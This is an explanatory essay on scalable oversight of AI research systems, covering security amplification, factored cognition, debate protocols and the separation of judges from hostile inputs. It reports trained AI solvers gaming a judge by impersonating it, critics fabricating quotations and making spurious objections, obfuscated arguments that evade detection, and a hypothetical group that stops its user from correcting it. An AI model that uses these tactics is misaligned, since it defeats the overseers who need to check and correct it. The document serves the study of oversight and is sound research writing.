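An argument that passed all the scrutiny anyone could give it would not be manipulation in Simon's sense either, but it could still be wrong. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in Mercury's orbit that there was probably unseen matter, perhaps a planet, closer to the Sun. The same kind of reasoning had led him to Neptune. A careful colleague who examined each step, and why it was convincing, could reasonably have agreed. The planet did not exist, and general relativity explained the irregularities in 1915.

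This kind of error matters as much as trickery in a research loop. Every copy would accept the argument for reasons it endorsed, and the false conclusion would go into the shared store. Security amplification might protect judges from being tricked, but it would not give them knowledge they all lack.

An author can also mislead by leaving things out, even if every step in the argument is sound. Checking each claim separately might reveal little, as with the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues studied. At least one copy would have to ask what evidence was missing, and the others would need a way to find it.

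### How small the pieces have to be

Christiano also sketched how one might show that breaking up queries makes them safer. A query is anything that one can ask over a text channel. He imagines a procedure for choosing queries at random, which sometimes produces a random string, sometimes a question about an event in his life, and so on. If µ(Q) is the probability that it produces the query Q, the complexity of Q is

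k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A query that comes up once in a thousand draws has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than one, at most 2ᵏ queries have a complexity of k bits or less.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy, and k⁰ the complexity of the most basic queries, which nobody can break down further. If, as hoped, k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ, the group could keep breaking down any query until each piece was below kᴬ, where by definition there are no attacks. The simplest attack on the group would then be more complex than the simplest attack on one copy, and the next round could start from this stronger position.

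For this to work, the pieces have to be simpler than the query they came from. Christiano's procedure helps by spending half its time choosing a random query and then one of the N subqueries that arise in answering it. A subquery Q′ therefore gets some probability from every query Qᵢ that could lead to it:

µ(Q′) ≥ Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

If the original query Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability of the Qᵢ, then Q′ is more probable than Q and so less complex. With 16 subqueries per query, the threshold is 1/32, so someone who saw only the subquery would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original query.

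"How many runs did [the experiment] include?" might easily pass this test. If it could have come from any of 1,000 equally likely queries, it is at least 31 times as probable as each of them, or about 5 bits simpler. "Did the third run of the new honesty method use different test items?" could have come from very few queries, so the formula does not guarantee that it is simpler. The pointers matter because they let a copy ask a general question about a particular thing without describing it.

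Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected that someone could find a better one. He also had to guess how complex the simplest attack on a person would be. For a thoughtful AI researcher who had been briefed on the known dangers, he felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ random queries not containing an attack. He felt unsafe with 10³⁰ and was unsure about the numbers in between. Saunders converted these figures into amounts of material that a copy could see:

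| What the copy sees | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 27 bits | 100 bits |
| Pixels of a greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 | 24 |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The last row works out to about 2.6 bits per word. That seems low for a short phrase, because no earlier text makes its first words predictable. The amount Christiano considered fairly safe is probably between two and ten words.

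People could partly test the lower figure. Christiano calculated that someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year. At that rate, ten people would need about 50 years to write 10⁸ queries. But Christiano suspected that even a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If so, ten people could do an equivalent search in 18 days to five years.

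Random testing could still miss some queries. A query with a probability of one in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of never coming up in 10⁸ draws. Even with the most favourable of Christiano's speed-ups, the ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to test 10³⁰ queries.

Simulated judges would be much easier to test than people, because a model can answer 10⁸ short queries without getting tired. The testers would still need to recognise bad answers, which is easy if the judge issues threats but harder if it makes a subtle statistical mistake.

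### Skills that people cannot take apart

Many human skills work only when a person sees the whole task. Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence well without being able to explain how, but she loses much of this ability if she can see only two words at a time.

Christiano agreed and proposed to break the task up anyway. No copy would see the whole sentence, so the translations would get worse. After enough rounds the system might have no knowledge of French left and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He hoped it could regain the lost ability by learning to use outside resources, including human translators.

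Christiano also sketched how copies might translate a sentence in small pieces. They would divide it in two at every possible point, list plausible meanings for each half and ask how plausible each combination was. Dai gave him a sentence about some undisciplined children who couldn't sit still, whose wording left it slightly unclear whether the other children could. Christiano thought his method would find one reading fairly easily. To find the other, the copies would have to go much deeper or search a very large database for similar uses.

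Judging research also depends on skills of this kind. An experienced researcher may look at a graph and feel that the result is too clean before she can say why. She would also distrust any argument for deleting her colleagues' results, however plausible its steps, but only if she could see the whole argument. Under low-bandwidth oversight, no copy sees both the steps and the conclusion, so none can react this way. The group would have to rely instead on explicit questions, such as whether the conclusion recommends something irreversible.

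Dai thought the loss would extend to understanding requests and wanting to help. Being helpful takes a lot of knowledge about other people that a person can't put into words. Without it, the copies would take requests too literally and might miss ambiguity. Dai doubted that they could safely learn these things from people outside the system. Large pieces of material might mislead an outside person, but someone given only small pieces could not use the skills the copies were asking for.

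Christiano replied that the small-piece judge does not need to be good at these things at the start, as long as it avoids working against its users and becomes more competent as more copies of it work together. He accepted that such a system might make mistakes a person would not, like misjudging what its user would object to. Dai wondered what advantage would remain over training a model on these skills directly if the copies did little more than carry out literal instructions.

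### A researcher reduced to a table

Saunders pointed out that a lookup table could replace a judge under low-bandwidth oversight. If the judge can receive only 10⁸ different inputs, someone could record its answer to each one. At 100 characters per answer, the table would take up about 10 gigabytes and fit on a phone. Anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do alignment research should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

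The doubt is not decisive, because a computer processor can run any program using a small set of very simple instructions, given enough time and memory. Simple parts can do complicated things if someone has worked out how to arrange them. Christiano asks whether answers to small queries can contain enough of that arrangement to produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning. *Towards formalizing universality*, a later attempt to make the question precise, raises the worry that some kinds of reasoning may work even though humans fundamentally cannot understand them. A team of humans, however large, might then never match a system that used such reasoning.

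In the processor comparison, the hard part is writing the program. Saunders argued that low-bandwidth oversight requires people to work out in advance much of what they might have hoped to leave to the AI. They would need explicit methods for breaking up research questions, weighing evidence and perhaps doing philosophy. When the instructions don't cover a case, a lookup table can't fall back on common sense as a high-bandwidth judge can.

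A sensible-looking way of breaking a question into parts can still result in a group working against its user without any member meaning to. Christiano gave the example of a group that first asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The second question could lead the group to pursue its current estimate of the user's values as effectively as possible, which might include stopping the user from correcting the estimate. He preferred to ask "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?", which allows for checking with the user. Dai and Saunders both knew his work well but had trouble working out what was wrong with the first version. The people writing instructions for millions of copies would have to get many such details right.

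Saunders concluded that with low-bandwidth oversight, humans would first work out how to reason explicitly and the AI would learn that, more than it would learn to reason from humans. This weakens the original case for simulating a researcher. A group of copies that each see only a tiny input might resist manipulation better than Maria does, but it would do so by leaving out much of what made her worth simulating. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use an explicit core of reasoning that people understood, and a 50% chance it would use a messy one learned from humans.

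Dai suggested combining the two kinds of oversight. A high-bandwidth group could design the small-piece system and then stop, so it would face fewer inputs and have less time to go wrong. In the discussion, one participant imagined a case in which a tree of 10²⁰ copies would very probably run into an attack but a tree of 10¹⁵ would not, and the smaller tree would still be big enough to do the design work. Another objected that if an attack did get through, the corrupted group might produce a design that misled the people who checked it.

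### Trying it with people

Christiano expected experiments to settle much of this, since humans can take the role of the copies. He spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic that people could reason this way, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to write software.

Ought tested whether groups of people can do complex intellectual work when each has very little context, an idea known as factored cognition. It first asked participants to solve problems in pieces and later to evaluate experts' work in pieces. At one stage, more than 60 people worked on its experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week.

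The experiment closest to this question involved arguments about film reviews. Ought (2020) wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about a review, then showed each participant a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. When participants judged only the main claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. When other participants judged one or two layers of supporting steps, the combined result was better than chance across a range of settings. The group caught some bad arguments because someone found a step implausible.

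This is evidence that people can spot a bad argument even when none of them reads all of it. But Ought described its analysis as exploratory and warned of limitations in its methods. An argument about a film review is also far shorter than a research paper, and the question it addresses has a fairly clear answer that someone can check by reading the review.

Longer arguments are also more likely to be rejected by mistake. Suppose one participant checks each step, wrongly objects to a sound step 2% of the time, and any objection causes the whole argument to be rejected. A sound argument with three steps would pass 94% of the time, but one with 100 steps would pass only 13% of the time. If three participants checked each step and the majority decided, the 100-step argument would pass 89% of the time, assuming their mistakes were independent. Voting on each step takes little work when the steps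 are small, but it would not remove systematic errors.

In other experiments on factored cognition, participants ran short of time. In one, people passed a problem along a chain, and each had ten minutes to work on it. Some spent their turn tidying up the notes and setting out the next steps, and some problems seemed to take more than ten minutes just to understand. A tree of people who had never read a textbook might need far more participants than anyone could hire to solve its hardest exercise, so disappointing results from small groups do not show that the idea fails. This also makes it difficult to say what result would count against the proposal.

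Language models could supply the missing participants. Ought explored this early on, and its models reached about 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions by breaking them down automatically. Models have improved so much since then that this figure is weak evidence of what they could do now.

Christiano also proposed an experiment aimed more directly at manipulation. Experimenters would pick a simple idea and test whether a group could make decisions on hostile inputs without any member encountering that idea. If the copies were language models, experimenters could run the experiment on a very large number of inputs and search every message for the idea.

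### Whether it could keep up

Even a secure group is of little use if developers can get much better research from a less secure system. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who also works on amplification, thought that a low-bandwidth judge was unlikely to be competitive. He said it would be nice if it worked, but he expected that developers would have to filter what the copies see to deal with strange, hostile inputs.

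Dai gave a more specific reason for doubt. An ordinary model can learn from examples to predict a property of a molecule. A group working in small explicit steps might have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, or rediscover quantum mechanics if the group hadn't been taught it, and either would be much harder for a model to learn than the prediction itself. Translation raises a similar problem, since a model can learn to translate without learning linguistics.

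Christiano accepted that this was a general limit on amplification. He thought the group might sometimes have to use rules that predict well for reasons nobody understands, and would then need a separate argument that those rules were safe. For a judge, that would bring back part of the original problem, because an unexplained rule for telling good research from bad might have its own weaknesses, and the group could not look for them by breaking the rule into steps.

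Christiano later added a note to his original proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution alone clearly could not work. Interest in it had largely faded by then or soon afterwards. Dai once searched LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion had taken place, and found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years. He asked whether people had decided the problem was unimportant, had found it too hard, or had too many other things to work on.

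The only answer he received came from someone who thought the proposals amounted to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved members, and saw no reason to expect the bureaucracy to behave well. Christiano had raised a similar concern himself. Ideas and habits that spread easily through a large group will become common in it, whether or not they serve the group's purpose, and breaking arguments into small pieces does not prevent this. He hoped security amplification could eventually deal with it by treating whole groups as members of larger ones, but said the question still confused him and that he lacked the tools to analyse it.

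## The case for having two AI systems argue before the judge

A group that breaks an argument into small pieces has to check all of them, because no member knows where a flaw might be. In debate, an AI system as capable as the one that made the argument looks for the flaw. The two systems argue for opposite conclusions, a judge decides which has won, and training makes the winner's behaviour more common. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping it would let people supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves. In a research loop, a simulated researcher acting as judge would hear an equally persuasive critic respond to every persuasive argument.

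### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to expose

Debate rests on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Any argument for a false conclusion must contain a false claim or a step that doesn't follow. An opponent can point to that flaw and ask for support. The support must contain another flaw, which the opponent can also challenge. The disputed claim gets smaller with every exchange until the judge can check it directly. Someone defending a true conclusion doesn't have this problem, because sound support exists at every level.

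*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change to a program that is too long for the judge to review. One system writes the change, and a second, the critic, looks for flaws. The critic objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function and argues that the value is right. The critic picks out one step that relies on a library of ready-made code, and says the library doesn't behave as the first system claims. The first system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one the company runs. The judge can then look up the version number without needing to understand the rest of the program.

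In a debate, the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is five levels deep, there are 100,000 claims at the bottom, and the judge examines one of them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) compares this to Go. A single game follows one sequence of moves, but if both players are strong, its result is also evidence about the sequences they avoided. In theory, if the debaters are perfect and have unlimited computing power, a judge with modest resources can get correct answers to questions whose full proofs would be exponentially long.

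Real debaters learn to do whatever wins, so Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. There is some reason to expect a critic to improve this accuracy. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, a rebuttal more than undid the effect of a misleading conversation. But a rebuttal only helps if the judge is still willing and able to consider it, and a message that makes the judge obey its author or stop listening would prevent that. The case for debate therefore assumes that such messages don't exist or that something else keeps them away from the judge.

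### Flaws that neither side can find

The premise also holds only if the opponent can find the bad step. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate efficiently. AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it appeared in experiments with human debaters.

Her example uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two different primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claim of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, a task so hard that a widely used form of encryption depends on its difficulty.

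If the honest debater guesses, it has a one in ten chance of choosing the right range. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again. After six rounds, the chance of having chosen the right range every time is one in a million. The dishonest debater almost always wins, even though its opponent knew from the start that the conclusion was false. Something similar could happen in research if both debaters had good reason to think a result was wrong but neither could find the mistake in a very long analysis.

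One earlier solution was to make debaters write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. This removes the problem but also much of the benefit. In the programming example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### A prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, makes the dishonest side do the searching. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim and various combinations of them are to be true, but doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that subclaim down further. The estimator gives new probabilities, and they continue until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly.

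The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with larger rewards for larger errors, and loses reward when its prediction is wrong. Before the last round, the reward depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its previous ones. In the last round, the reward depends on the judge's answer.

In the prime-number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, while also stating that they cannot all be true. Suppose the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. In a simplified version with one round, it gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Its average gain is

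0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can only profit by knowing better than the estimator where the flaw is, and an obfuscated argument works precisely because nobody knows.

This protection comes at a cost to honest provers. An estimator can now attack a correct argument by being slightly doubtful about every part of it. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that small doubts don't overturn, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong,

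probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × δ.

Suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug because 40 of 60 found that it works. Ten of the 40 would have to turn out the other way to make the conclusion false. If each of the 40 had less than a one in four chance of being wrong, the conclusion would still have some chance of surviving, however the errors were related. This argument has a ρ of 4. If a conclusion instead needs all of 60 steps to be correct, ρ is 60, and a one in 60 chance of error at each step could be enough to overturn it every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may need to be handled separately, for example by proof-checking software, while debate handles claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

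The protocol's two main results are called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover with a stable argument, who knows the right answer to every subclaim in it, is guaranteed a minimum average reward, however powerful or dishonest the estimator is. Soundness means that for any prover there is an estimator, using only somewhat more computation, that limits the prover's average reward roughly in proportion to how often its answers are correct. A prover that is right 70% of the time can get at most about 70% of the honest prover's minimum, plus a small margin, so its best strategy is to answer almost all questions correctly. A prover without a stable argument tends to lose even if its answer is right, so the protocol is less useful in exchange for being safe.

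The July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability. The results are less practical when each step has many subclaims, because the estimator's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way.

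More importantly for a research loop, the theorem assumes the judge's answers are true. If the judge is wrong about the claims at the bottom of the debate, being honest in the theorem's sense means correctly predicting what follows from the judge's mistakes.

### What the judge has to get right

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an agent that does AI research in a sealed datacentre. The agent works on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days and returns something like a research paper. Developers train it through debate and continue the training during deployment.

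One of their main assumptions is "good human input". They write that "(simulated) human inputs" must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions the judge actually receives. The inputs are simulated because, in their sketch, a model stands in for the human who decides each debate. They therefore divide the assumption in two. The people being imitated must make only limited systematic errors about the world, and the model must make only limited systematic errors about what those people would say. Better imitation helps with only the second requirement.

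They worry less about random mistakes, which should average out over many rounds of training. To look for systematic mistakes, they suggest holding trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the judge's answers. They acknowledge that a judge who does well at mathematics may do badly on questions without a known answer, and that people may have biases nobody has noticed. To rule out a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, they would test whether it was capable of this. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't think current techniques can support the argument as a whole.

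Developers would hold several debates about a finished paper and use it only if the judge found it true in every one. As with votes among copies of a judge, repeating the debate guards against random errors but not systematic ones.

A judge who sees only the end of a debate can also miss a problem that no single claim reveals. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a debater who uses a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that every subclaim might be true but the argument would be invalid. Some forms of debate let the opponent expose this by questioning a debater about several parts of its argument, but prover-estimator debate does not. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate as it stands can supervise automated alignment research, for the related reason that it has no good way to combine evidence that shares a common source.

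### Letting the opponent overwrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a way to tolerate some systematic errors without knowing where they are. He assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions of a specified kind. The opponent may then replace the judge's answers on that fraction of questions with any others.

A proponent argues that a statement is true, and an opponent tries to refute it. The opponent also chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent's answer replaces the judge's. The proponent wins only if its argument would survive any choice of marked questions within that limit.

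If the proponent is relying on the judge's mistakes, the opponent can mark the questions the judge got wrong and supply the correct answers. A dishonest opponent can also use this rule to replace correct answers with false ones, so an honest proponent needs an argument with some redundancy.

Suppose the proponent claims that a new training method makes models more honest, and ε is 1%. If its case depends on whether one particular test measures honesty, the opponent can overwrite the judge's answer to that question and win. Now suppose there are five tests, any three of which would establish the claim, and questions about each test make up 0.4% of the total. To defeat the argument, the opponent has to overwrite the answers about three tests. That would take 1.2% of questions, which is over the limit, so the proponent wins.

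A rule covering every possible question would be far too large to write down. Irving proposes using a saved copy of the opponent in its place:

1. Developers give the debaters the question and save a copy of the opponent before the debate starts.
2. They ask the copy about a random sample of questions to make sure that it doesn't reject too many of the judge's answers. With a limit of 1%, it could reject up to about 100 in a sample of 10,000.
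3. The debate begins. When it reaches a question for the judge, the copy says whether to reject the judge's answer. If it does, the opponent can supply another one.
4. The developers reset the copy after every question, so it can't change its rule as the debate goes on.

The copy would have to work out in advance which answers to reject across the whole debate, and this could be very hard. Irving is also unsure how well the approach works for debaters with limited computing power, who can only mark sets of questions they can describe efficiently.

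### Which questions the error rate describes

A judge's error rate depends on which questions it is asked. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10,000 out of a million questions of the kind that come up in ordinary research, an error rate of 1%. Training teaches debaters which questions help them win, so a skilled dishonest debater might steer every debate towards those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong every time, even though its error rate on ordinary questions would still be 1%.

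Less precise steering would also cause many errors. If debates were ten times as likely to end on any given question from the 10,000 as on any question outside that set, the judge would be wrong about 9% of the time. If they were 100 times as likely, it would be wrong about half the time.

In Irving's protocol, how much the opponent can correct also depends on which questions the limit is measured against. If the limit is 1% of ordinary questions, the opponent can mark all 10,000 and protect the judge completely. But to enforce that limit, developers need to know what the ordinary questions are and how common each kind is. They can always see which questions come up in debates, so they could easily enforce a limit of 1% of those instead. If the judge is wrong about all of them, though, the opponent can correct only one in a hundred.

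*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studied small models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. Between steps 101 and 150 of one training run, the judge accepted 99.97% of the model's complete wrong answers and 97% of its unfinished wrong answers. The judge therefore gave almost no protection against wrong answers, though it may still have been right about the correct ones.

### Wei Dai's objections

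Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε. Developers want the judge's opinion mainly on questions whose answers they can't look up, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Irving replied that more resources sometimes make answers more accurate, so a team with more expertise and time could answer a sample of the same questions. Its disagreements with the judge would give some idea of the error rate, provided that developers knew which kinds of question to sample. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on the research they wanted, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", but expected developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

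Neither method measures the judge's true error rate, which the protocol requires. A larger team finds mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but it probably shares the mistakes that nearly all experts make. The second method shows how much protection a developer can add before correct arguments start to lose, which may be less than the judge's errors require. In the example of the five tests, raising ε from 1% to 1.2% lets the opponent defeat a correct argument. A developer who noticed this would have a reason to keep ε at 1%, whatever the true error rate was.

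Dai's other objection is about which arguments could survive the overwriting. He compared the judge to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any computer program would eventually stop. No real program can do this for every case. Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program stops, and the limit on overwriting is a fraction of all possible programs. Only a tiny share of those programs are relevant to the one being debated, so the opponent can overwrite the oracle's answers about all the relevant ones and stay well within its limit. The proponent can then win only if it can prove its claim without the oracle, in which case it didn't need the oracle.

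Dai wasn't sure how relevant the comparison was, and asked whether the opponent gets to choose its rule after seeing the question. In the version with the saved copy, the opponent does. Irving's reply discussed how to set ε but didn't address the comparison.

The same difficulty can arise in ordinary research. If questions about each of the five honesty tests made up 0.004% of the total instead of 0.4%, an opponent with a limit of 1% could overwrite all the answers for 250 such tests. Almost any specialised claim would then be impossible to defend. Developers could instead set the limit as a share of questions about honesty tests alone, but they would need to know how often the judge is wrong about those questions, and it might be wrong about most of them.

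In a separate discussion of the safety case, Dai worried that debate would push simulated humans towards questions unlike any they had considered. He thought that people deal with such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and may be hard for AI to learn. He also thought that people easily accept wrong philosophical arguments and are hard to talk out of them.

Irving shared the concern but was more optimistic. He compared this to using Newtonian physics before anyone had discovered relativity. Physicists could know the range of speeds and distances over which they had tested the theory without knowing what would replace it. Similarly, debaters might be able to convince a judge that a question lies outside the range where the judge's methods are reliable, even if they couldn't convince it of the right answer. The system would then decline to answer some questions that its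 debaters could have answered. Irving thought this might be acceptable unless success required perfect answers, as in a contest between several AI systems.

The search for a planet inside Mercury's orbit is an awkward case for this hope. Astronomers had a sign that Newton's theory was failing, but after the success with Neptune they took it as evidence for another planet. A judge in their position might well have rejected the argument that the question was outside the theory's range. Dai made a similar point about formal theories of reasoning. People know these theories are wrong on some questions but can't say exactly where the theories are right.

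### Whether debate helps judges

In early experiments, people wrote one or two rounds of arguments about a story, but these did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The best-known positive result came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their AI debaters could read a science-fiction story, but the judges answering questions about it could not. Debate raised AI judges' accuracy from 48% with no help to 76%, and human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%.

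A judge who can't see a story gains a lot from hearing what is in it, but this doesn't show that debate helps a judge who has all the relevant information and reasons badly about it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debate without hidden information didn't consistently do better than having the judge answer directly. A judge in a research loop would usually be of this second kind, since it could open the same code and data as the debaters but would have trouble interpreting them.

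Results since then have also been mixed. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped judges assess contested claims, including judges who started with a mistaken view. Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games the same year. For a given difference in skill, weaker systems successfully oversaw stronger ones most often in debate, but success became rarer in all four games as the stronger system improved.

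Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic added 7 to 16 points to a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally in three of five pairs of models, and made no difference in the other two.

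Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges in the successful pairs accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, with little change in how many correct ones they rejected. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges checked much less themselves once a critic was present, and treated its opinion as evidence. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer could test whether both conditions hold before relying on a simulated judge.

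In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges who already had an opinion. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of their human judges to start with the wrong general view. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim in three short turns each. The table compares these results, from debates where nothing was hidden from the judge, with the 2024 results, from debates about stories the judge could not see.

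| Question and judge | Correct without or before debate | Correct with or after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, AI judges | 48% | 76% |
| Hidden story, human judges | 60% | 88% |
| Little-known science, human judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science, GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Little-known science, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Little-known science, Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

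The change for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People who questioned a single AI system arguing for one side did not become more accurate (51.3% before, 48.8% after), so hearing both sides seems to have mattered. Combining the votes of several human judges, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. But each question had only two possible answers, and individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time after hearing an honest debater argue for the right one.

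AI judges had less to gain from debate because they probably already knew many of the facts. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, though their experiment did not test this directly. The claims debated depended more on knowledge than on long chains of reasoning, and nobody had trained the debaters to find the judges' weaknesses.

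Other kinds of help can leave people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told evaluators that a model was right most of the time but not always. The simple oversight methods tested in the study had no overall advantage. After doing research online, evaluators became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

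### Training two systems against each other

Most of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to debate. The original proposal was to train them, which should improve their arguments but also gives them many chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested such training on difficult mathematics problems with known answers. They used the answers to measure accuracy but not to reward the models. A weaker, fixed AI model judged whether each solution was correct.

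Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, it was adding comments that impersonated the judge in about 90% of cases. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Adding a critic that received more reward whenever the solver received less kept the judge accurate for much longer and the solver's accuracy steady. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the known answers determined the reward. The steady accuracy matters more than the two extra points because, on a question without a known answer, nobody could tell when to stop training before the solver began to exploit the judge.

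The critic also exploited the judge's weaknesses. In early trials with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders had likewise relied on saying more than their human rivals. A limit of 50 to 150 words curbed this, but it also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and methods, debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In similar work that year, Wells and colleagues found that debate training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

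Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, although the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

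Kenton and colleagues tested the premise of debate more directly in a further experiment. They used the known answers to train a critic to recognise wrong solutions, and it learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. A stubborn simulated researcher might resist some persuasive but wrong arguments, but would also be harder to correct when mistaken.

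## The case for keeping hostile inputs out

The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained found the judge's weaknesses because training rewarded them for winning. If nothing in a research loop were searching for ways to fool the judge, manipulative arguments might be rare. Developers could therefore try to keep such searches and their outputs away from the judge, which may be easier than building a judge that can withstand manipulative arguments.

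### How rarely people find such texts

David Udell's version of this view focuses on adversarial questions, which change a researcher's goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. In a tree of copies, a copy whose goals had changed this way could slant the answers it sends to the copies above it, and those copies would have no reason to distrust the answers.

Udell thinks such texts probably exist. Natural selection did not make human brains secure, and people have read only a tiny fraction of what someone could write. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible messages of 280 characters. If each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had taken in a billion words, the total would be only 10²⁰ words. Nearly all the unread messages are nonsense, but Udell expects a few would immediately change a reader's goals, perhaps including some that look like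 nonsense.

Udell is optimistic because humans have spent a great deal of effort on writing and arguing, and have produced few texts that corrupt a thoughtful reader. A system that only thinks as people think should therefore rarely come across one. Computer searches have no such track record. Udell compares the difference to that between choosing library books at random and reading the books recommended by someone who wants to convert you.

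In one of his examples, a copy uses a powerful theorem prover to check his plans for unforeseen consequences. The program returns a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of him unless he acts in a certain way. He looks for a mistake, finds none and gives in. No real person has yet encountered a convincing argument of this kind, and the copy does so only because he runs a search that no human mind could carry out.

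Udell accepts that political manifestos have given many people radically new goals. He thinks developers can deal with this risk by carefully choosing which researcher to simulate, warning that person about such arguments, and imitating only how they think while doing research.

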